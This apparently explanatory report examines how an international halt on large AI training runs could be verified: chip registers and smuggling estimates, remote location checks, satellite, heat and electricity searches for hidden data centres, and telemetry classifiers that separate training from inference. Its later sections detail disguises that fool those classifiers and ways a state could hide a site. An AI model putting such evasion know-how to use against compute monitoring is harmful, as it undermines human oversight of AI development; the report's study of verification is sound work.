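Resale creates the same problem further down the supply chain. In the largest American smuggling case so far, prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees sent servers worth $2.5 billion to a company that passed many of them on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes the prosecutors as saying that this company had no capacity to store or use so many servers. A visitor to its premises could have noticed that even if every invoice was in order.

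Shipping papers also sometimes contain clues to chip smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* describes a study of shipments through Southeast Asia by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade. Some valuable consignments had no recorded weight, insurance or freight cost, and their declared values were suspiciously round numbers. But chips also cross borders legitimately for testing, so an unusual route alone is weak evidence of smuggling.

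### The chip balance

Suppose the world held 10 million H100-equivalents and the records were uncertain by 1%. Then 100,000 could be missing without anyone being able to tell. If a violator collected them in one place and used 40% of their theoretical speed, the calculation would be:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

(5 × 10^26) ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

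The missing chips could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in just under five months. That is about 25 times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4.

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were operating. The total sold has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, and will reach about 66 million by the end of 2026 if that rate continues.

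| Stock (H100-equivalents) | 1% of the stock | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million (illustration) | 100,000 | 145 days | 7 hours |
| 20 million (sold by end of 2025) | 200,000 | 72 days | 3.5 hours |
| 66 million (projection for end of 2026) | 660,000 | 22 days | 1 hour |

These times are the worst case, because chips scattered among hundreds of owners can't easily work on one training run. Even so, a 1% margin is far too wide for the draft treaty. A thousand H100-equivalents could reach the treaty's upper limit within weeks, so inspectors would want fewer than a thousand to be unaccounted for. In a stock of 20 million, they would have to account for all but 0.005% of the chips.

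Outsiders can't count chips nearly this precisely. Epoch AI bases its public estimates on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The estimates cover five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and leave out smaller ones. Epoch AI infers the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from two large data centre campuses, which it estimates hold about 1.3 million of them, or roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents, according to its *AI Chip Sales Documentation*.

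Inspectors would do much better with access to chip makers' books and serial numbers, but even careful checking would not help with chips that a state left off its first declaration.

Inspectors would also need to count chips that have been sold but are not yet running. Epoch AI assumes that chips take about three months to go from sale to use, which implies that 4 million are in lorries, warehouses and unfinished data centres. Inspectors who counted only running chips would miss a fifth of the stock.

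Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Inspectors could therefore cover most of it by dealing with five companies, but the other 29% is equivalent to nearly 6 million H100s.

### Old, resold and broken chips

Companies would have sold millions of chips before any agreement set up a register, but rapid growth means that most of those chips would be recent. If the stock grows 3.3-fold each year, 91% of it is less than two years old, and the sales records should still be available. The older 9% would have been about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

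Scher and colleagues propose registering the largest clusters first. Owners of 10,000 or more H100-equivalents would have to report them on the first day, owners of 1,000 by day 10, owners of 100 by day 100, and owners of 16 in the second year. These deadlines roughly match the time each cluster would need to reach 10^24 FLOP. Large data centres could stay in place once inspectors had secured them, while clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into shared, monitored buildings. Owners of these smaller clusters could keep their chips there, encouraged by cheap electricity, or sell them to the government.

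After that, both the seller and the buyer would have to record every resale, so if one failed to report it, the other's entry would reveal the omission. China already has a busy resale market, partly because Chinese law doesn't forbid selling chips that the United States won't export. In 2024 Wall Street Journal reporters counted more than 70 distributors advertising online, and the Chinese government could start with them if it wanted to register these chips.

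Owners could easily explain missing chips by claiming that they broke. If 2% of a stock of 20 million chips failed in a year, owners would write off 400,000, twice the 1% margin in the table. Inspectors would therefore need to see each broken chip, match its serial number and watch it being destroyed. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site. They also suggest monitoring the repair trade.

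### Inspectors who count, or chips that report

The two main ways to confirm that a chip is at its registered location are to send inspectors to the site and to have the chip respond to a signal sent from a distance.

Scher and Thiergart judge that physical inspection is feasible today. Each state lists its data centres and the chips in them, and inspectors check that a random sample of the listed chips is there. If 1% of the chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, however many chips are listed. If only 0.1% are missing, the inspectors need a sample of about 3,000. They can then attach seals that reveal tampering and install cameras at the exits, so that they don't have to repeat the whole check at every visit.

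Inspections would cost little compared with the hardware. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $300 million, so a resident team of inspectors costing $3 million a year would add about 1% annually. Political agreement would be harder to secure, because governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their most valuable computing sites. Without seals and cameras, an owner could move chips between visits.

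Remote checks of a chip's location rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret digital key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 km of distance. If a server in Singapore receives the reply after five milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km, so it could be in Malaysia but not in China. A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network also causes delays.

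*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the Washington think tank IAPS, puts the precision of such methods at 10 to 1,000 km. Satellite positioning is more precise, but IAPS notes that a cheater can fake the signals with equipment costing about $200. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that the signals often can't get through a data centre's walls.

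IAPS estimated that the software and servers for remote checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET were more cautious, calling the cost "feasible but non-trivial" in *Tracking AI Chips*. They also compared remote checks with inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. In Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explained that inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than remote checks in any scenario. The researchers would use inspections mainly to follow up on suspicious signals.

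This result is about smuggling, and it doesn't carry over well to a halt. An export officer only needs to know whether a chip has left the permitted country, but an inspector under a halt would need to know whether it was in the declared hall or in a secret one across the city. A reply that placed the chip within 100 km wouldn't show which. A server inside the hall would locate the chips more precisely, but inspectors who could install one could also count the chips. A cluster can also train a model without any outside connection. If its chips stopped replying, inspectors would know they were missing but not where to look.

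The secret key is another weakness, because anyone who extracted it could make a different device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think that a capable state, with the chips in its own laboratories, could probably extract the key from existing chips. They expected in 2024 that sufficiently secure chips would take at least two more years to develop, and then more than a year to make up most of the stock. Fitting tamper-proof cases around existing chips might be quicker, but workers would have to find and handle every chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead of a key. Their prototype recognised up to 100% of chips correctly, though only in small tests.

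Each side would also distrust tracking software that the other had written. American calls for location tracking in chips have already led China's cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denies this, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. In the United States, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy also objects, warning that compulsory location checks could create new openings for hackers. Rival powers would therefore have to rely mainly on physical counts, at least for several years. Remote checks would be more useful in third countries, where the likely violator is a smuggler rather than the government.

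### How many chips have already gone missing

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and these controls are the closest existing test of a chip register. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

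Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. It added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the likely sales per dealer, which gave a median of about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, although both estimates draw on some of the same cases.

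The weakest assumption is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI used a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

One case looks very much like a failed chip balance. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by late 2025, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it found equipment containing about 86,000. The other 50,000 (about 111,000 H100-equivalents) are 37% of the imports. The gap alone isn't enough to tell where the chips went, and Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China. According to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), Reuters has since reported that a former Megaspeed executive allegedly helped send Chinese companies at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

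The evidence from 2026 consists of individual cases and gives no new total. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August over exports of Nvidia's B300 chip. In October, American authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. The security firm Lava found 32 B300s at internet addresses that appeared to be in China, using monitoring pages that the operators had left open to the internet. Lava cautioned that the traffic could have been rerouted from elsewhere, as The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports.

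A newer method looks for traces of the hardware in finished models. Before training, a program fills the model with random-looking numbers whose arrangement depends partly on the type of chip. The researcher Will Depue found that some of this pattern survives training. He reported signs of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in six Chinese models, and his method was correct for 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware (Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*). This could help inspectors check a developer's declaration, but it can't show where the chips were, and Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad.

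Nvidia plays down chip diversion, telling reporters in October that the amount found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent". Even if correct, that figure covers only what prosecutors discovered. CyberScoop recounts that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. By December 2026 he acknowledged that some chips had reached China.

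Smuggled chips are missing from American records, but their Chinese owners know where they are. Under a halt, Beijing could find and declare them. If it declared 500,000, that would fit Epoch AI's estimate, but so would 1.5 million, so American inspectors could not tell from their own records whether another million were hidden.

### American law on chip location

Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The last senator whose consent was required agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass that bill.

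The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be remote checks or site visits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be unannounced. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound because an owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it.

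The American chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States must run its location software, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*. The software combines network delays with a signature from a certificate built into each chip. Nvidia's statement and software suggest that remote checks can work to some extent, but they don't show that the checks would withstand a determined government.

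The bill's main limitation for a halt is that it covers only exports. China would want the same assurance about chips inside the United States, and it would be unlikely to trust servers run by Nvidia or the US government to provide it.

### Chips made in China

Western sales records don't cover chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese customers. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier in public estimates, shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, compared with Nvidia's 2.96 million, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Huawei's share of the world total is small, but at this rate it would ship about 530,000 H100-equivalents a year. If outsiders underestimated that figure by 20%, they would miss more than 100,000.

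Foreign governments can narrow the estimate without inspections. Chinese factories still use many imported machines (ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China), so equipment makers know roughly how much capacity they have sold there. But a factory's capacity only sets an upper limit on its output. To learn how many AI chips it made, inspectors would need its wafer and packaging records and counts of the memory stacks delivered. They would also need to find out how many of the chips that Huawei allegedly obtained from TSMC are still in storage.

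The Match Act, another measure that negotiators have attached to the defence bill, would force US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). This could slow China's production of AI chips, but it would also push Chinese factories towards domestic machines. Foreign companies would then hold fewer of the records that an inspector could compare with China's declaration.

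## Looking for undeclared data centres

If a state left chips out of its declaration, the other parties would have to search for places where it might be running them. A working AI data centre is easier to find than chips in a warehouse, because it needs a steady supply of electricity and has to get rid of heat. The amount of electricity and heat depends on the size of the forbidden training run.

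### How big a hidden site would have to be

Suppose a state wants to finish a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. An H100 working at 40% of its theoretical speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. With its share of the cooling and other equipment, it uses about 1.4 kW. The site would need:

(5 × 10^26) ÷ (7.8 × 10^6) = 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

(6.4 × 10^19) ÷ (4 × 10^14) = about 160,000 H100s

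160,000 × 1.4 kW = about 225 MW

The ban in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts at 10^24 FLOP, 500 times less, so a site that could break it in the same 90 days would also be 500 times smaller. The costs in the table assume roughly $30 billion per gigawatt for a complete AI data centre, a rule of thumb from Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

| | 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 10^24 FLOP in 90 days |
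|---|---|---|
| H100s | 160,000 | 320 |
| Power | 225 MW | 0.45 MW |
| Cost of building and chips | About $7 billion | About $14 million |
| Visible cooling | Banks of large cooling towers or long rows of chillers | Units like those on a hotel or supermarket |

Both sites could be smaller still. An H100 works nearly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most leading developers now use for training. At that speed, the large run would need about 80,000 chips and 113 MW, and the small one would need about 160 chips and less than a quarter of a megawatt.

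### What a satellite picture can reveal

Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centres from warehouses and factories by looking for a combination of cooling equipment, backup diesel generators and a substation. The cooling equipment is outside the building or on its roof, usually in rectangular units with fans on top. The generators stand in rows, and the substation is where power from the grid arrives. A large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

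At 225 MW these features are hard to miss. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each on a Google building in Omaha, and calculated that they could remove 210 MW of heat, which almost exactly matched a permit document. Each fan is 5.5 metres across, or about 18 pixels in a good commercial satellite picture, where one pixel covers 30 cm.

A satellite can photograph the 320-chip site too, but an analyst would have no reason to pick it out. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the visible signs diminish as a site shrinks. At about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, a site typically has cooling towers or large chillers. 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres, and a bank of cooling towers would look odd beside such a small building. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared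 with 43% of larger ones. At 1 MW, the site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and offices. At 100 kW, everything fits into a 12-metre container, and the outdoor units resemble the air conditioning on 43% of American commercial buildings.

A test by the researcher Joshua Clymer fits this pattern. His program for recognising data centres identified every site above 10 MW in his sample but missed four smaller ones of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

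If the threshold is right, it protects fairly well against the large run, which would take 10,000 H100s about four years. But the same chips could exceed the draft treaty's limit in three days.

Finding an unknown data centre is harder than recognising one in a picture. According to the Federation of American Scientists' report, by a trained imagery analyst, satellite pictures are poorly suited to finding even very large data centres from scratch, because the buildings can be too generic. The report describes automated detection as mostly conceptual. A program that wrongly flagged one building in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false alarms in a search of a million industrial buildings. Commercial pictures cost from $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so covering all of China once would cost at least $140 million. A government with its own satellites would not have to buy pictures,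 but its analysts would still have to sort through the false alarms, and clouds would still block the view.

A cheaper method is to look for new construction. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with pixels ten metres across, which are too coarse to show a cooling fan but sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Analysts can then buy sharper images of the few places where something large is being built. This method works only while a site is under construction, and it won't reveal chips installed in an existing building.

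Aircraft and drones can take much sharper pictures than satellites, and from an angle, but they need access to the airspace, which a state with a secret site could refuse.

### Heat and other signs of operation

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so a 225 MW site has to release about 225 MW of heat into the surrounding air or water. In March 2026, the London company SatVu launched a satellite that can photograph heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, day and night. The company says a future fleet could pass over the same place up to 20 times a day, according to DataCentreNews UK.

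SatVu's example for investors, shown in Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, is a heat image of a cryptocurrency mine in Texas. It shows that a large computing site is visible by its heat. But cryptocurrency mines, like AI data centres, are halls full of chips running day and night, and a heat image can't show what the chips are computing. Steelworks and cement kilns are also hot. SatVu already knew where the mine was, so the image is little evidence of how small a site could be found without knowing where to look.

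Ordinary satellite pictures also show some signs that a data centre is operating. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the picture. Epoch AI uses these smears, parked cars and water vapour above cooling towers to judge whether a finished building has started operating.

### Electricity records

AI data centres usually draw power at a high, almost constant rate, while demand in most commercial buildings falls at night. An inspector with access to a utility's records could list the customers with large, flat demand and ask what each one does. The list would also include cold stores, telephone exchanges, factories that run continuously and cryptocurrency mines. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW and individual sites of up to 500 MW.

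A list of sites drawing 10 MW or more would still be short enough to work through. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, which was probably too low even then. A 100 kW data centre would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial electricity customers.

This method depends on the utility, and a government running a secret project may own the utility. The project might also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce as much as a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a military could plausibly supply a large site without the grid. It would then have to hide the reactor too, and the site would still give off heat.

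Koopmanschap and Barten rate the three physical methods as follows. Where a cell has two ratings, the second applies if the owner is actively hiding the site.

| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | Works; partly | Works; fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aerial pictures | Works; partly | Works; fails | Partly; fails | Fails |
| Electricity records | Works; partly | Partly; fails | Partly; fails | Fails |

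### Purchases, money and communications

A state can control what is visible at a data centre more easily than it can control what its suppliers know. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests monitoring purchases of the equipment that data centres need. For a 225 MW site, this would include large transformers, backup generators, cooling plant, and the switches and cables that connect 160,000 chips.

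Transformers and generators are weak evidence by themselves because factories and hospitals buy them too. High-speed networking equipment is stronger evidence, since few customers other than AI and scientific computing centres need so much of it. Declared data centres would order the same products, so investigators would look for a combination of orders that doesn't match any declared site. Small sites would be harder to spot this way. A 320-chip site needs only about 40 servers and a half-megawatt power connection, and many suppliers routinely handle orders of that size. As with chips, foreign sales records would not cover equipment a country makes for itself.

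Financial investigators would look for payments, such as the $7 billion that must go to builders, suppliers and staff. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to detect chip rentals and the hiring of researchers. A large state could hide $7 billion in a military budget, where it would look like any other secret programme. A single company or rich individual could afford the $14 million for the small site, and the spending could pass for an ordinary purchase of computers.

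Signals intelligence means intercepting communications and breaking into computer networks. Scher and Thiergart would use it to monitor AI developers, data centres and chip producers. Its chance of finding a project depends less on how much power the project uses than on how many people know about it and how carefully they communicate. It can also reveal a site's purpose, which overhead images cannot. For example, an intercepted discussion of a training run would distinguish an AI project from a cryptocurrency mine or a military computing centre that the treaty permits. But a careful team might send no such messages, and neither Koopmanschap and Barten nor Scher and Thiergart estimate how small a project this method could find.

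*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts national intelligence work, including spies, hacking and interception, among six main layers of verification, alongside whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. It treats satellite images and public information only as less robust supplements. It also notes that other countries can't easily check the results of intelligence work. A government that has intercepted a message may not want to share it, because that would reveal how it was listening.

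According to Scher, nuclear arms control agreements from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 explicitly allowed each side to monitor the other with its own technical means and prohibited interference with that monitoring. An AI treaty could include the same rules.

### What independent trackers have found

Epoch AI began its public map of AI data centres in November 2025 with 13 of the largest American sites, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026 the map covered an estimated 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI built the map from commercial satellite pictures, permits, company statements and news reports, without access to government secrets.

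Epoch AI's power estimates are also fairly good. The true figure should be within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate about 80% of the time, so a site estimated at 225 MW would probably use between 160 and 315 MW. Epoch AI's largest known mistakes came from misidentifying cooling equipment. It once estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which is impossible for a building of that size, because it had mistaken one type of cooler for another.

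The 46% could be higher or lower than the share of hidden sites that a search would find. Epoch AI concentrates on the biggest sites and hasn't tried to find them all, so most of the missing 54% are probably ordinary data centres that nobody has looked for. But the owners of most of the sites it did find weren't hiding them. The New York Times, for instance, had reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. Epoch AI's analysts then searched the county for cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

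They have also found data centres by accident, coming across one of Amazon's and one of Microsoft's while looking for part of a Meta data centre in Ohio. This is encouraging, but they were searching a business park where they already expected to find a data centre.

Epoch AI says that it misses many sites below 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount of compute. Some larger sites lack the usual signs. For example, Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. This weakens the claim that everything above 10 MW is recognisable, although Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips use more power.

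Pictures are more reliable for checking a site whose location is known. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' report shows that the foundations were still unfinished that month and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, a flight over a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI revealed 35 gas turbines, while permits covered 15, according to the same report. Inspectors could use pictures like these to check whether a site had grown beyond what was declared.

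### How long a secret project could last

There appears to be no published estimate of how long a secret national AI project could stay hidden. Construction times give some idea of how long outsiders would have to notice one. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for all sites on the map it describes.

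Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows one Chinese site from the start. Builders began clearing land near Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, and by August 2026 the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of computing equipment. With 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, that is just enough for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Outsiders could thus watch the site for almost three years before it was big enough for such a run. However, the project was public from the start, when it was launched with an official ceremony, and some of Epoch AI's details come from Chinese announcements.

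The chance of finding a secret site in that time depends on how good each search is. Suppose analysts searched a country every three months and had a 20% chance of spotting the construction each time. After two years, or eight searches, the chance of having found it would be 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%. With a 5% chance per search, it would be 34%, and they would need nearly three and a half years for an even chance. The 20% and 5% figures are invented, and the formula assumes that the searches are independent. In practice, analysts who missed a site once would probably miss it again.

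If the chips went into a suitable building that already had power, there might be little construction to notice. Most of the time to find the site would then be during the run itself, which would last 90 days, or about three days if the violator had 10,000 H100s and only wanted to pass the lower limit.

### Would the searchers succeed?

One argument that a large hidden site would be found is that it has to evade every detection method at once. A 225 MW project needs 160,000 chips, as much power as a small city, years of construction and billions of dollars, and thousands of people would know something about it. If four independent methods each had only a 40% chance of exposing it, the chance that all four would fail is 0.6^4, or 13%. Searchers also need only enough suspicion to request an inspection, not proof from satellites.

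A declaration would make the search easier, because analysts could exclude the declared sites and concentrate on the rest. Only a limited number of other places have tens of megawatts of steady electricity demand and heavy cooling. Inspectors could visit hundreds of cryptocurrency mines and factories over a few years if the host state agreed. Intelligence agencies also have better satellites than the commercial ones that Epoch AI used to cover nearly half of the world's AI compute.

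Sceptics' strongest objection is that nobody has tested these methods on an AI data centre that a capable state was trying to hide. The good results come from data centres whose owners held ceremonies, applied for permits and issued press releases. A government can keep permits and utility records secret, close its airspace, and put the site where other heavy industry or military activity would explain the power and heat. Scher and Thiergart caution that methods for detecting underground building work may not show whether it is for a data centre. The four methods in the calculation also aren't fully independent, because a single decision, such as using an existing industrial site, would weaken several of them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide but that nobody could rule it out.

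Outsiders are more likely to discover a site of 100,000 chips or more if a state builds it on bare ground, because they would have years to notice the work. They are much less likely to find a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owner takes care to hide it. Remote sensing is almost no help in finding sites with fewer than 1,000 chips, and 320 chips are enough to break the draft treaty's main rule in 90 days. To find sites that small, inspectors would have to rely on the chip register, intelligence and people who reveal what they know.

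Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge in verifying limits on research, mainly because a small hidden cluster is enough to test many new ideas. He knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. The same chips could run AI systems that work on research problems and write the code for experiments. Most of that work still needs human experts, who might leave evidence or report the project. Scher expects AI systems to take over more of it, possibly all, in which case a secret project would need only the chips and a copy of a capable model.

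## Checking what declared data centres are used for

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves most AI chips running at declared sites, where a violator could record forbidden training as serving customers. Inspectors would therefore need evidence that these chips only run existing models.

As with OpenAI's pause, a data centre's total power use would not be enough to show what it is being used for. Inspectors could learn more from how the power varies from second to second, from the data passing through the cables, or from rerunning some of the computations themselves. Methods that reveal more also intrude more on the owner.

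### How training differs from running a model

AI chips mostly multiply and add large tables of numbers, which is the main work in both training and inference. To answer a question, a program runs the text through the model's weights, which is called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works back through the model from the error in the output to calculate a correction for every weight. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. An operator can switch a chip between training and inference by loading different software.

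| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per token | Forward and backward pass, about three times as much | Forward pass only |
| Memory | Weights, corrections and running averages, commonly about 16 bytes per weight, plus intermediate results | Weights, commonly 2 bytes each or less, plus the current conversations |
| Communication | All groups of chips combine their corrections after each step, often many gigabytes | Each group works alone and exchanges little except text |
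| Timing | A regular cycle that all chips share | Irregular, as requests arrive |

By these figures, a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 GB of memory to run, which fits on two H100s. Training it takes more than 1,100 GB, or at least 14 H100s.

The regular cycle arises because the chips in a large training run have to stay synchronised. They all calculate for a moment, then wait while they exchange corrections. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle of roughly one second. Calculation takes up 55% to 80% of the cycle, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange.

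Most of these differences between training and inference arise because developers run each efficiently, and a developer who accepts slower training can reduce them. Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction, because the model spends much of the run attempting tasks, which is inference, and only the weight updates are training in the narrow sense. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary may stop being a reliable basis for rules as the two kinds of work converge.

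The draft treaty also permits small training runs, and medium-sized ones with approval. Inspectors at sites that host these runs would have to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones, which is harder than detecting training.

### Readings from the chips

The least intrusive evidence is telemetry, measurements a machine reports about its own operation. Nvidia's chips can report their power draw, temperature, memory use and several other quantities every second without slowing down. These readings contain no weights, code or customer data.

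*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) tested whether a program could recognise training from nine such readings. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 trained a model, 352 did inference, and 185 did other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari disguised the work in 421 of the training runs.

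Their classifier first separates machine learning from other computing, relying heavily on how much memory and power the chip uses. It then separates training from inference using only how the readings rise, fall and repeat, not their absolute levels. An operator therefore can't pass off training as inference just by holding the chip's power at a typical inference level. The pattern over time is essential, because when Rahman and Tajdari looked only at the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, 35% of the 286 non-training set-ups they tried fell within the range for training.

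The classifier correctly distinguished training from everything else in 98.2% of half-minute windows. It missed about 1% of the training windows and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others. A hall of 10,000 chips running only legitimate inference would therefore produce about 300 false alarms every half-minute, so inspectors would have to look for chips that the classifier flagged repeatedly. Even repeated flags might be false alarms, since an unusual but legitimate job could be flagged every time.

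Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they invented new disguises and retrained the classifier to catch them. The table shows the share of disguised training that the classifier detected. The last column is the most relevant to a halt because it covers disguises that were missing from the classifier's training data.

| Type of disguise | Classifier trained on no disguises | Classifier trained on other disguises |
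|---|---|---|
| Irregular or reduced use of the chip | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Less memory, or imitation of other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Training mixed with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combinations on one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Training spread over several chips | 72–100% | 100% |
| Designed with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

Once trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier caught that disguise every time. A violator would therefore want a new disguise, and would benefit greatly from a stolen copy of the classifier. Inspectors would have to keep the classifier secret and update it often.

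The results for several chips are encouraging because large training runs need many chips. But the largest machine in the experiments had only eight chips, while reaching the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days takes about 320 H100s. Rahman and Tajdari expect bigger runs to be at least as distinctive, because their chips must communicate more, but they have not tested this.

They also argue that training can never look exactly like inference, because it takes three times as much energy per token. But telemetry doesn't show how many tokens a chip has processed. An operator could therefore keep the energy use unremarkable, but only by training more slowly.

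The experiments assume that the owner can't falsify the readings, which is plausible for a cloud company watching its customers but not for a state reporting on its own data centres. Rahman and Tajdari say that a regulator could trust the readings only if the chips had tamper-resistant hardware. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff wrote the draft treaty, so outside replication would be valuable. Rahman and Tajdari have published their code and invited others to defeat the classifier.

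### A meter the owner doesn't control

Inspectors could install a power meter instead of relying on the chips' own reports. Rahman and Tajdari found a hint that this would help when they plugged a desktop computer into one. Some disguises that altered the graphics chip's readings made the rest of the computer work harder. The whole computer then drew 180 to 230 watts more than the chip reported, compared with 68 to 80 watts more during ordinary work.

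Kimpson and colleagues studied a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre. Their program searches the readings for the regular cycle of training and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down, which happens in real runs when a chip overheats or a network link becomes congested. A simpler test for a fixed cycle detected 98% of steady runs, but only 23% of runs with moderate drift. The new program detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of honest cases. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, provided that each covers no more than half a second.

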